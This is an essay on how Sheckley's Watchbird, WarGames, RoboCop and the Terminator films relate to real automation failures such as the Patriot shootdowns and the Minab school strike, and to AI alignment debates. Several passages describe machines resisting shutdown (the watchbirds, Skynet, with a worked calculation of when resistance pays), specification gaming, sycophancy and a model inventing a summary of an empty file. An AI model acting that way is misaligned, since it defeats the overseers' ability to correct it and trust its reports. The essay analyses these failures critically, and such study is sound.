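In Robert Sheckley's *Watchbird* (1953, reissued online in 2009), the American government wants to stop murders before they happen, a narrower aim than the happiness of mankind. Scientists have found that most murderers give off unusual brain waves and glandular secretions just before they strike, so seven companies build flying machines, called watchbirds, that detect these signs and stun the attacker. The machines would stop about 70% of murders. To stop the rest, the makers add circuits that let the watchbirds learn.

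One manufacturer, Gelsen, dislikes the learning circuits but can't say why. His chief engineer, Macintyre, asks whether he is afraid that the machines will wake up and decide to rule the world, and Gelsen admits that it may be something like that. Macintyre answers that a watchbird has no more will of its own than a thermometer. That ends the discussion, because rebellion is the only danger either man can name. Macintyre is right, but the watchbirds later cause a disaster without any will of their own.

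Macintyre then recites the conditions built into the circuits:

1. The purpose is to stop living organisms from committing murder.
2. Murder is an act of violence that consists of "breaking, mangling, maltreating or otherwise stopping the functions of a living organism", where the attacker is also a living organism.
3. Certain chemical and electrical changes give most murderers away.
4. Some living organisms commit murder without showing those changes.
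5. The watchbirds can detect these others by data that fit condition two.

He calls the scheme foolproof. The table follows the watchbirds' main interventions in the order in which Sheckley tells them.

| What the person is doing | What the watchbird does | Does condition two cover it as written? |
|---|---|---|
| A panicking thief is about to shoot a grocer | Stuns him | Yes |
| A hired killer, who feels nothing, takes aim | Knocks him down repeatedly, then kills him | Yes |
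| A slaughterhouse worker kills animals | Knocks him out | Yes |
| A prison warden reaches for the switch of the electric chair | Knocks down the warden and two guards | Yes |
| A farmer raises his whip to a horse | Knocks him off his wagon | Yes, as "maltreating" |
| A hunter aims at a deer | Stops him from firing | Yes |
| A fisherman tries to feed his starving family | Keeps him from fishing | Yes |
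| An old man swats at a fly | Gives him a mild shock, which kills him | Yes |
| An engineer tries to switch off a watchbird | Knocks him out | Only if a watchbird is alive |
| A surgeon makes an incision | Drives him off, and the patient dies | Arguably, since a cut breaks the body |
| A driver reaches for his ignition key | Hits him each time | Only if a car is alive |
| Farmers try to plough | Forbids it | Only if the Earth is alive |

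### Two separate faults

The watchbirds don't need to extend their definitions for most of the cases in the table, although Sheckley writes that they keep doing so. Deer and flies are living organisms. A machine that applied condition two to everything it saw would have stopped the fisherman on its first day. Even the potatoes that the watchbirds later defend are biologically alive.

Condition three hid the fault for a while. The scientists had found the brain waves by studying actual murderers, so the signal reflected the ordinary meaning of murder without anyone having to define it. Fishermen presumably don't give off the signal. Condition five let the watchbirds act without the signal and go by the wording alone.

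The makers could have used the traditional English legal definition of murder, which is the unlawful killing of a human being with malice aforethought. "Human being" would have exempted the hunter and the fisherman, "unlawful" the executioner, and "malice" the surgeon. Macintyre sees this too late and says that they should have qualified the conditions. Gelsen doubts that they could have, because they would first have needed to know exactly what murder is and why. He is too pessimistic about the cases in the table, since one added phrase would settle most of them. But he has a point about harder cases such as self-defence, where courts still disagree after centuries of practice.

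The engineer, the driver and the ploughing farmers suffer from a different fault, which the learning circuits added. After many complaints, Washington orders a temporary shutdown. The watchbirds have no central control, so the makers can only switch them off one at a time as they come in for their weekly check. One company switches off about a quarter of its machines. The rest receive data on the shutdowns and infer that a watchbird, whose functions can stop, must be a living organism. Their order to protect life now covers their own lives and overrides their order to return, so they stay away from the factories. They then infer that if a metal thing that runs is alive, a car is alive too.

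*Watchbird (1953) by Robert Sheckley*, a short review on a University of Sydney site, attributes the catastrophe to learning combined with absolute literal-mindedness. Literal-mindedness explains the fisherman but not the car, because a literal-minded reader knows that cars aren't alive. The watchbirds reason by loose analogy in that case, and no person checks a conclusion before it becomes the premise of the next one.

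The watchbirds also share everything they learn. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of deciding that cars are alive. If they learnt separately, about one would interfere with drivers, and someone could repair it. With sharing, a single mistake would spread to the whole fleet, and the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

### Good results at first

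In their first weeks, the watchbirds cut violent crime by half and then by half again. People go back to the parks after dark, and Gelsen decides he was wrong to worry. When he hears about the slaughterhouse worker, he suggests the meat packers mechanise.

The crime figures could not have revealed the problem, because they counted only the murders that the watchbirds failed to prevent, not the innocent acts they stopped. As long as the machines mostly met robbers and killers, the written definition of murder covered the same acts as the makers' own idea of it, just as "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behavior for the agents in CoinRun during training.

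The watchbirds' own figures do even more damage. Under their widened definition, murders have shot up since they began work, so they conclude that stunning people has failed. Their original instructions allow them to kill a murderer when all other means fail, a provision Macintyre left off his list, and they start giving lethal shocks. Real homicides meanwhile rise by half because the machines are busy "guarding cars and slugging spiders", as a policeman puts it.

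The watchbirds let people starve because starvation is not an act that one person commits against another. Asimov's First Law forbids robots to allow harm through inaction, but the Nestors in "Little Lost Robot" lack that clause. Williamson's humanoids follow a similar clause, and it leads them to ban even wooden toy blocks, in case of splinters. A duty to prevent harm needs a limit, but a machine without that duty will do nothing to stop a famine.

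### The Hawks

Macintyre recalls that Australians got rid of their rabbits by spreading a germ that attacked nothing else, and the companies that make the watchbirds set out to build a mechanical equivalent, the Hawk. Hawks are faster and better armoured than the watchbirds and have learning circuits for hunting. Macintyre had talked about a circuit to restrict the watchbirds, but the Hawks get none because speed matters most. They choose their own targets because remote control would be too slow.

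Gelsen proposes letting the watchbirds wear out instead. The other manufacturers nearly riot, with good reason, because the machines would last another six months to a year without repairs and parts of the country are already short of food. But only Gelsen asks what the Hawks will hunt when the watchbirds are gone, and Macintyre has no answer. The story ends as a Hawk that has so far attacked one kind of living organism, "metallic like itself", discovers that there are other kinds.

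The germ was safe for everything except rabbits because it could infect only them and couldn't change its target. The Hawks have neither safeguard. As with the watchbirds, their makers describe the target as a kind of living organism, let the machine revise that description by itself, and provide no way to recall the machine. Leaving out the learning circuits wouldn't have been an easy fix, since the watchbirds were learning to take cover and the daily kill had already dropped from 72 to 50. But a fixed lifespan or a remote off switch wouldn't have made the Hawks any worse at hunting.

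The watchbird and the Hawk are both autonomous weapons by the definition diplomats now use. The experts' 2025 draft would have ruled out both, because it limits target types and duration and requires that a weapon not significantly alter its own mission.

### How well the story has lasted

Sheckley anticipated several real problems. Broad definitions cause much of the specification gaming that Krakovna and colleagues collected. Copies of one model also share its faults. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, partly on the basis of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new version flattered people and praised bad ideas everywhere it was used. OpenAI said that its automated tests and user trials had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company began to withdraw the update three days after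 releasing it, an option Gelsen did not have with the watchbirds.

The watchbirds' learning after release is a weaker parallel to language models. Developers usually fix a model's weights before releasing it, and although an agent may keep notes on its work, it doesn't rewrite the concepts of every other copy within a second. The closest parallel to the watchbird network is the cycle of updates, in which people check each new version, though perhaps not closely.

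The watchbirds' failures of understanding are the least believable part of the story. One of them picks out a hired killer who is leaning calmly against a wall, with no unusual brain waves and his gun still in his pocket, which would require knowing a great deal about people. Yet it has no effect when a prison guard shouts that an execution isn't murder, or when a driver explains that his car isn't alive. In 1953 it was natural to suppose that a machine could excel at detection without understanding meaning. Any current language model can explain why a fisherman is not a murderer, and can probably explain why a vegetarian might object to fishing.

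### Misunderstanding or indifference

Williamson's robots are harder to dismiss on those grounds. The humanoids run banks, deceive people tactfully and notice when Underhill shudders. They know that the man who wrote the Prime Directive wants to change it, and they stop him. Unlike the watchbirds, which don't know what their makers meant, the humanoids have every chance to find out, but they act on the directive anyway.

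Many who worry about advanced AI think that the second case is the real danger. Bostrom's example in *Superintelligence* is a machine whose goal is to make people happy, and which puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. It may understand that its programmers didn't mean this, but doing what they meant isn't its goal. *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger, makes the same argument. Acting on somebody's intention requires both understanding it and having a motive to follow it. Greater intelligence improves the understanding but doesn't supply the motive, just as learning why evolution gave people a sex drive doesn't make them give up contraception.

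In Bostrom's version, the programmers must install the goal while the machine is still too simple to understand what they want, so they have to write it as a formula. By the time the machine understands them, it already has the formula and a reason to protect it. Sledge built his machines just this way.

The main reply is that developers build language models in the opposite order. A model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including murder trials, fishing manuals and arguments about the death penalty. Developers then train it to behave in a particular way, largely by rewarding answers that people, or other models following written principles, rate highly. By then the model already has roughly the human concept of harm, and the training can use that concept instead of a dictionary definition. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes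 from bad about as well as most people, so its judgements could serve as a specification of human values, which earlier writers had expected to be extremely hard to produce. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of those writers, answered that he had expected the difficulty to be in getting a capable machine to act on human values, not in getting it to understand them.

The reply weakens the argument from timing. It also makes a pure watchbird failure unlikely in any machine built around a good language model, at least in familiar situations. It does less to rule out indifference, because human judgements are only part of what shapes these models. Developers also train them on tasks with automatic scores, such as code that has to pass a set of tests, and a test is another written definition. The watchbirds had a similar mixture, a signal drawn from real murderers in condition three and a formula in condition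 five, and they went wrong by following the formula. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that further reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks made models game their specifications more often. After such training, a model can understand the request as well as before but be somewhat less inclined to carry it out. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already noticed that the file was empty when it made up the summary.

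## Weapons that misjudge the situation in WarGames and RoboCop

Williamson's humanoids knowingly override what people want, but a weapon can do as much harm by following a sensible order if it misjudges the situation. In the *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer" (March 1968), a new computer, the M-5, takes command of the starship *Enterprise* for a war game. It mistakes the mock attack for a real one and fires at full power, killing everyone aboard another ship. Captain Kirk gets it to agree that it has committed murder and deserves to die, so it shuts itself down. Kirk's argument works only because the M-5's inventor copied his own mind, including his sense of guilt, into the machine.

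### How the computer in WarGames is stopped

*WarGames* (1983) opens with a drill in which the US Air Force sends its missile crews a launch order without telling them it is a test, and 22% of them fail to launch. Officials respond by handing the launch controls to WOPR, a computer with no conscience, which runs simulated nuclear wars around the clock.

David Lightman, a teenager in Seattle, dials into WOPR by accident while looking for unreleased video games. He picks "Global Thermonuclear War" from a list and takes the Soviet side. At NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, the screens show Soviet missiles, and the staff believe they are real until someone traces them to a simulation. David hangs up, but WOPR keeps playing. It replies "What's the difference?" when he asks whether this is a game or real.

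In WarGames, the officers mistake a simulated attack for a real one and nearly launch missiles in response. The computer, WOPR, makes a different mistake. It has a clear goal, to win the game, but its program doesn't distinguish moves that would kill people from moves that wouldn't.

The officers are easier to correct than WOPR. Stephen Falken, who wrote WOPR's original program, asks the commanding general whether the Soviets would really launch an unprovoked attack so large that America would have to annihilate them. The general holds off on retaliating and calls the bases due to be hit first, and the staff there answer. WOPR then locks the NORAD staff out and starts working out the launch code. They can't unplug it, because the computers in the missile silos would treat a shutdown as the destruction of NORAD and launch.

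David makes WOPR play noughts and crosses against itself. Working backwards from the finished boards shows that neither side can force a win. WOPR draws game after game, then runs through its war plans in the same way and finds no winner in any of them. It concludes that "the only winning move is not to play" and abandons the launch.

At the end of *WarGames*, WOPR still does not distinguish a game from a war, and it stops only because of how its program defines a win. Suppose a plan would kill 90 million Americans and 100 million Soviet citizens. If winning means losing fewer people than the enemy, the plan wins by 10 million and is worth launching. Wiener's war-game machine uses this definition, so it wins on points and sacrifices the nation. But nobody wins if winning requires one's own country to survive, and the film's happy ending depends on Falken having written something closer to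 that definition.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

NORAD had already mistaken a simulation for an attack. On 9 November 1979, its screens showed a large Soviet missile strike. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, staff were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow crossed into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape, which the collection describes as a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact fault.

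The same data appeared at the bomber force's headquarters and at the Pentagon. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, the latter without the president aboard. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data ran for three minutes, that NORAD took eight minutes to decide no attack was under way, and that the incident inspired *WarGames*. Nobody was hurt. The computers had only displayed missiles, and people sent up the planes and then called off the alert.

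In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip apparently caused a false missile warning. NORAD's computers sent out routine messages saying that 000 missiles had been launched, but some of the zeros turned into twos, so headquarters saw reports of 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, but commanders stood them down because the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual.

One of these alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. He heard that 250 missiles were on their way, then 2,200, and was a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. The National Security Archive dates the incident to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The count of 2,200 looks like an error caused by the faulty chip, but the count of 250 does not.

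Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, warned him to expect more false alarms but was sure that "human safeguards" would keep any of them from causing a launch. The political scientist Scott Sagan has been less confident, arguing that the officers might have been more nervous if one of these alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

On 26 September 1983, less than four months after *WarGames* opened, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile, then of four more. The alarm came at a bad time, because three weeks earlier Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed into their airspace, killing 269 people. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a malfunction. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radar never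 confirmed any. The satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflected from high clouds, which resembled the glare of rocket engines. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, begins *Army of None*, his book on autonomous weapons, with that night.

Petrov doubted the attack because it was too small to make sense, and Falken doubts the one in WarGames because it is too big. Both judgments depend on knowing why a country might go to war, which a satellite can't assess by comparing flashes of light with the pattern of a launch.

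The silo computers in *WarGames* treat silence as proof of destruction. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed a similar system, called Perimeter, in case an American strike killed its leaders. It could set off a retaliatory launch under certain conditions, such as a loss of contact with those leaders and the detonation of nuclear weapons, but a few officers in a deep bunker still had to send the final order. The film's silos can launch without a second sign of attack or a person's involvement.

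### What Reagan's question led to

Writers often credit *WarGames* with changing American policy. The usual version comes from the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016). In his account, President Ronald Reagan saw the film at Camp David and a few days later described the plot at a White House meeting, where he asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey came back a week later and said that "the problem is much worse than you think". Memos and studies followed, and 15 months after asking the question, Reagan signed a classified directive, NSDD-145.

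Much of this is well supported. The White House's *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983) records that Reagan was at Camp David on 4 June, the weekend the film opened. Lawrence Lasker, one of the screenwriters and a friend of the Reagan family, has said he arranged the screening. Reagan's personal diary shows him meeting congressional leaders on 8 June, the date given for the question, and a 1991 biography by the reporter Lou Cannon describes him retelling the plot. A former aide who had watched hundreds of films with Reagan wrote in The Washington Times (2018) that this was the only one he knew to have affected the president's thinking in office. The exchange with Vessey is less well supported. Later retellings, such as New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*, take it from Kaplan.

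The film's effect is harder to judge. The computer scientist Willis Ware had warned in 1967 that outsiders could get into shared computers, and the screenwriters consulted him, so the president was asking experts about a risk that one of them had already raised. *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (CIA, 1983), which the CIA's archive catalogues under 1 September 1983, appears to be a draft of the directive. If that date is right, officials had a text within three months of the meeting. The film most likely sped up work on a problem that some of them already recognised.

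The final directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), sets out how the government should protect its computers and communications from spies and intruders. It does not cover whether a computer should control missiles, or how to stop one from mistaking a drill for a war. *WarGames* contains both dangers, a teenager who breaks in and a machine that can't tell what is real, but the policy addressed only break-ins. Reagan had also asked about break-ins. In New America's account, his next words were "Could someone break into our most sensitive computers?"

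WOPR never malfunctions in WarGames. It plays the game that David chose, and unlike Skynet it isn't hostile to its makers. People remembered this less clearly over time, and the aide's article describes a computer that "goes haywire".

### ED-209 and the dropped gun

The same plot takes only a couple of minutes in *RoboCop* (1987). Omni Consumer Products, a company that runs the police in a future Detroit, wants to replace officers with a heavily armed two-legged robot called ED-209. At a board meeting, the executive Dick Jones has a junior colleague, Kinney, point a pistol at it. The robot tells Kinney to put the weapon down and gives him 20 seconds. Kinney drops the pistol at once, but ED-209 steps forward and keeps counting while technicians pull at its wiring. When the time runs out, it shoots him dead, which Jones calls a glitch.

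The order to drop the gun is reasonable, and police officers give it every day. RoboCop never explains why the robot doesn't register that the man has obeyed. Perhaps its sensors failed to pick out the pistol on the carpet, or perhaps it recorded that he was armed when the countdown began and never checked again. Better cameras would fix the first problem, but the second would require a rule that the robot check again before firing. In either case, someone should have been able to switch it off, and it didn't need live ammunition for a sales demonstration.

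Out-of-date information may also have contributed to a real disaster a year later. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Several crew members had reported that the plane was descending towards them, but it was climbing. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, suggests that the ship's computer may have given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked about the old number would have received accurate information about the American aircraft, which was descending. The crew received no alert that the numbers had changed.

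### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. In semi-automatic mode it needs an operator's permission to fire. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes, which brings it close to the definition of an autonomous weapon that states have been negotiating at the UN. *Machine Failing* counts 12 Patriot engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, including three that involved friendly aircraft.

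Early on 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both men aboard. The battery's computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors, on both sides. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado coming in to land fitted them. The plane's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that the crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal. It also had little outside information because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

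The computer put the wrong symbol on the screen, and the soldiers launched the missile. They had about a minute to decide and were trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

The advice to trust the system is good only when enemy missiles are common. Suppose it detects 99% of missiles and misidentifies one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile (these figures are invented).

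| What is in the sky | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 enemy missiles, 1,000 friendly flights | 99 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| 1 enemy missile, 20,000 friendly flights | about 1 | 2 | 33% |

Both rows describe the same machine. In 2003 the coalition quickly won control of the air, as Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* points out, so the crews' situation was much closer to the second row than they had been trained to expect.

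Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, and no one was hurt. Commanders, meanwhile, wanted a second look before anything fired, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, according to the engineering psychologist Hawley (2017) in *Patriot Wars*. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning that the crews should prepare in case they had to shoot. But a battery in automatic mode fires at a hostile track as soon as a launcher is ready. The battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

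The third incident therefore involved a misread order in the strict sense as well as a misjudged situation. The director had either forgotten which mode the batteries were in or never knew. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley, who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992. That mode's engagement logic came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space, but the Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the air is full of traffic that is hard to identify.

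*Machine Failing* traces the trouble further back, to a procurement process in which soldiers try out software only when it is too late to change the design. Exercises had already shown that the Patriot had difficulty telling friend from foe, and a Pentagon task force wrote in 2005 that it was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a fix. Hawley recalls an early control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could have changed the settings. The Army fielded the panel because it had already paid for it. *RoboCop* satirizes a similar fault in procurement when Jones complains that he had a guaranteed military sale for ED-209, with 25 years of spare parts, and asks who cares whether it worked.

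Requiring a person to approve every shot would not fully solve the problem. A person did approve the shot at the Tornado, and Hawley accepts that ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step. People can also die when a defence fails to fire. In 1991 a timing error in the Patriot's software let an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. The officers who dealt with the nuclear false alarms had at least a few minutes to check other sensors, while the crew that fired at the Tornado had one minute and a single screen.

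### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, but officials involved in it described the findings to Bloomberg, whose account also appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed that by 2017 a wall separated the school from the base. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the database.

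The US military entered the site and other possible targets into Maven, Palantir software that uses AI to combine more than 150 kinds of data for commanders. Maven listed the site among its recommended targets for the first day. Staff had once needed hours to prepare such lists, but much of that work now took several minutes. Some staff expected Maven to flag stale information, though the officials couldn't say why. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

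No autonomous weapon was involved in the Minab school strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that the reporting does not show an AI system choosing the school by itself, and the American commander has said that people make the final decision on every target. But the people reviewing this target were mostly looking at the same wrong entry, so adding reviewers did little good. The unit that checks for danger to civilians might have checked other sources, but Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for this work. Central Command's team had been cut from ten people to one, and nobody from these teams reviewed the site. UN investigators concluded in September that the United States had acted recklessly and that the strike was a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds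 to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

Three years earlier, Reynolds (2023) had warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that defence officials' talk of Terminators draws attention away from "mundane" uses of AI such as sorting data for targeting, and gave Palantir's software as an example. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind each target for reasons to disqualify it. The function has already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work cited in the Los Angeles Times article.

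## The Terminator and the diplomacy of autonomous weapons

The Terminators that American defence officials like to mention come from two films by James Cameron, *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991). In both, a military computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war to get rid of humanity, then sends robots to hunt the survivors, including Terminators, which pass for people. The audience learns what Skynet did from two short speeches, only one of which mentions an attempt to switch it off.

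In the 1984 film, Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, tells Sarah Connor how the war began. He says the military connected a new computer to everything and trusted it to run everything. The computer then came to see all people as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side", and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them.

The 1991 film adds that Skynet's operators tried to shut it down before it attacked. Skynet's makers first put their computers into bombers, which fly perfectly without crews, and the government then hands over strategic defence as well. The system learns quickly and becomes self-aware on 29 August 1997, which frightens its operators into trying to shut it down. *I know now why you cry*, a Compound Intelligence newsletter article on how someone might build such a system, recounts that Skynet takes the attempt as a threat and fires missiles at Russia, knowing that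 the retaliation will kill billions of people.

Retellings of the Terminator story often leave out the operators' attempt to shut Skynet down. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) uses the story as a thought experiment about regulators who fail to see their own weaknesses, and in its summary Skynet attacks before anyone in government realises what has happened. That fits the speech in *The Terminator* (1984). In *Terminator 2* (1991), however, the operators do realise, and their attempt to shut Skynet down starts the war. Noticing sooner would have helped only if they had also had a safe way to switch it off.

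### How much of Skynet is a misread order

Neither film gives the wording of Skynet's order. Suppose it was to defend the United States and its nuclear forces against attack. An enemy planning a first strike would want to disable the computer that controls the response, so a machine that identifies attackers by their actions would count its own operators as attackers if they tried to shut it down. Reese's speech fits this reading, since he describes Skynet's idea of a threat expanding from the other side to everybody, much as the watchbirds' idea of murder grew to include fishing. The silo computers in *WarGames* also mistake a shutdown for an attack, and nobody considers that a rebellion.

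Skynet's first reaction could come from misreading its orders, but the war it starts is a rebellion. A defender that mistook its operators for attackers might lock them out, as WOPR does. Skynet instead arranges for Russian missiles to destroy the country it was built to protect, which even the most literal reading of an order to defend America would not allow.

Skynet's self-awareness is less important than the film makes it seem. Imagine a machine that gains *V* by finishing its task, gains nothing if people switch it off, and loses *C* if it resists and fails. If its chance of resisting successfully is *p*, it does better by resisting whenever *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. With *V* at 10 and *C* at 90, it should resist only if it has more than a 90% chance of success. Skynet controls the missiles, so it would almost certainly succeed, and it would resist for the sake of almost any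 task. This result doesn't depend on the machine being conscious or hating people. It suggests keeping *p* low by not giving the machine control of the missiles, and designing the machine so that it loses nothing by being switched off.

Skynet's makers also make a mistake that doesn't depend on the story's science fiction. They infer from the bombers' perfect record that the computers can be trusted to decide who the enemy is, but a record of flying well is very little evidence of that ability.

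### The Terminator that takes orders

The hero of the 1991 film is a Terminator too. The human resistance has captured it, reprogrammed it to protect and obey the young John Connor, and sent it back in time. John makes it swear not to kill anyone. Soon afterwards it shoots a security guard in the legs and says he'll live. This keeps the promise, but it would horrify most people who had asked for one. Later it fires a huge machine gun at a line of police cars, and its display shows zero human casualties.

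At the end, the Terminator asks Sarah to lower it into molten steel so that nobody can use its parts to build Skynet. John orders it not to go, and it goes anyway. Most of the film follows a machine that obeys orders, once too literally, and disobeys only so that it can be destroyed, although people remember the film for a machine rebellion. Both the rebellious machine and the obedient one came up later in the diplomacy of autonomous weapons.

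### Whether fiction moved the campaigners

Human Rights Watch put the phrase "killer robots" in the title of a report in November 2012, and a coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots the following April. In *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter (2016) objected that scholars often assert links between popular culture and policy but seldom investigate them. To examine whether science fiction films had inspired the campaign, she interviewed leading advocates at length and attended its main events.

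Carpenter was working with what political scientists call constitutive theories. On a constitutive theory, fiction gives people shared pictures and words, which affect what they can recognise as a problem and discuss with strangers. On a simple causal theory, by contrast, somebody watches *The Terminator*, becomes afraid and joins a campaign. Constitutive influence is harder to test because it doesn't happen at a particular moment.

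Her case fits the second account better, and the campaigners seem to have used fiction more than they were motivated by it. Several of the organisations had already campaigned against landmines and cluster bombs. To these campaigners, film comparisons were useful for attracting journalists but made the subject easy to laugh off. They did learn to use them. Carpenter cites two 2014 pieces by Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots".

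Interviews with campaigners are weak evidence of The Terminator's influence. People are poor judges of what influenced them, and a campaigner who wants diplomats to take her seriously has a good reason not to credit the film. The interviews also can't show what moved the governments that campaigners were lobbying. But those governments did respond quickly. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records informal expert meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, after which states set up a formal group of governmental experts.

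### The Pentagon's own Terminators

Officials who might one day order these weapons also referred to the films. In January 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the American armed forces, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum". He asked what happens when a machine that can kill also has artificial intelligence, who answers for it under the laws of war, and how anyone would know what was in its mind, if it had one. In 2017 he told senators he didn't think it was reasonable to put robots in charge of taking a human life.

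Selva's conundrum combines both fears. It makes sense to ask who is responsible when a weapon misidentifies a tractor, but asking what is in the weapon's mind fits the rebellion plot, or at least a machine with its own aims. The Terminator label made the two questions sound like one problem. Reynolds notes that such talk can also make faster development look like the way to safety. A side that expects others to have such weapons will want them too.

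The American government's formal statements had a different tone. Tom Watts and Ingvild Bode listed the stories about intelligent machines in the first two *Terminator* films and looked for them in US written submissions to the CCW between 2014 and 2022. They found hopeful stories about what they call "machine guardians". *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) later built on this study. The table shows the guardian's three traits beside scenes from the film.

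| Trait of the guardian | In *Terminator 2* | In the case for autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Protects people from harm | Shields John from a more advanced robot | Fewer people get hurt |
| Carries out human commands | Stops killing because John says so | Commanders' decisions take effect as intended |
| Uses force with superhuman accuracy | Fires at police cars and kills nobody | Weapons hit what they aim at and little else |

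A 2018 American working paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomous weapons argued, among other things, that munitions could deactivate themselves when no longer needed and that automated targeting could spare civilians.

Watts and Bode conclude that people can use the *Terminator* stories to support regulation or to oppose it. That seems right, and it corrects the common assumption that the films only help the campaigners. Because the study interprets texts, it can establish that the State Department's arguments resemble the films, but not that the films inspired them. American officials had been praising precision weapons as humane since at least the Gulf War of 1991, and a lawyer could arrive at all three arguments without having seen either film.

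The diplomatic version also leaves out the guard with the injured legs and the robot's last act of disobedience. The guardian's accuracy depends on always knowing who is who, and the Patriot crews of 2003 did not know that.

### What people in four countries said

Bode and three colleagues studied whether these stories reach the public outside the countries that produce most of them. In December 2022 and January 2023, they surveyed 508 people in France, 510 in India, 508 in Japan and 511 in the United States through the polling company YouGov. Respondents read short descriptions of four kinds of story. In "dominance" stories, AI makes weapons smarter and more capable. In "uprising" stories, a malevolent superintelligence overthrows its makers. The third kind is about what it means to be human, and the fourth is about machines as companions or guardians.

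In all four countries, Dominance was the most familiar story and the one most people said had influenced them. Uprising came next everywhere except Japan, where 34% said that none of the stories had influenced them, compared with 9% in India. The researchers then asked whether and how popular culture had affected people's thinking on regulating such technology in real life.

| Country | Said that popular culture had influenced their views on regulation | Answered "I don't know" when asked how |
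|---|---|---|
| India | 57% | 50% |
| United States | 51% | 42% |
| France | 39% | 58% |
| Japan | No figure given; 51% were unsure | 76% |

According to the article's conclusion, most respondents in France, India and the United States reported an influence, but 39% is not a majority. With samples of this size, the gap between India and the United States could just about be due to chance. The Indian respondents answered online and in English, so they are hardly typical of India. Of their explanations, 15% were unusable, including some apparently copied from websites or written by an AI.

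The second column casts doubt on the first. A person who says films changed her mind on regulation but can't say how may be right, or may only have wanted to please the interviewer. Bode and colleagues acknowledge this and make no firm judgement on how far fiction affects views of regulation. Surveys that ask people directly for their reasons are a poor way to find out, and an experiment by Carpenter and Young found no measurable effect on most of the population.

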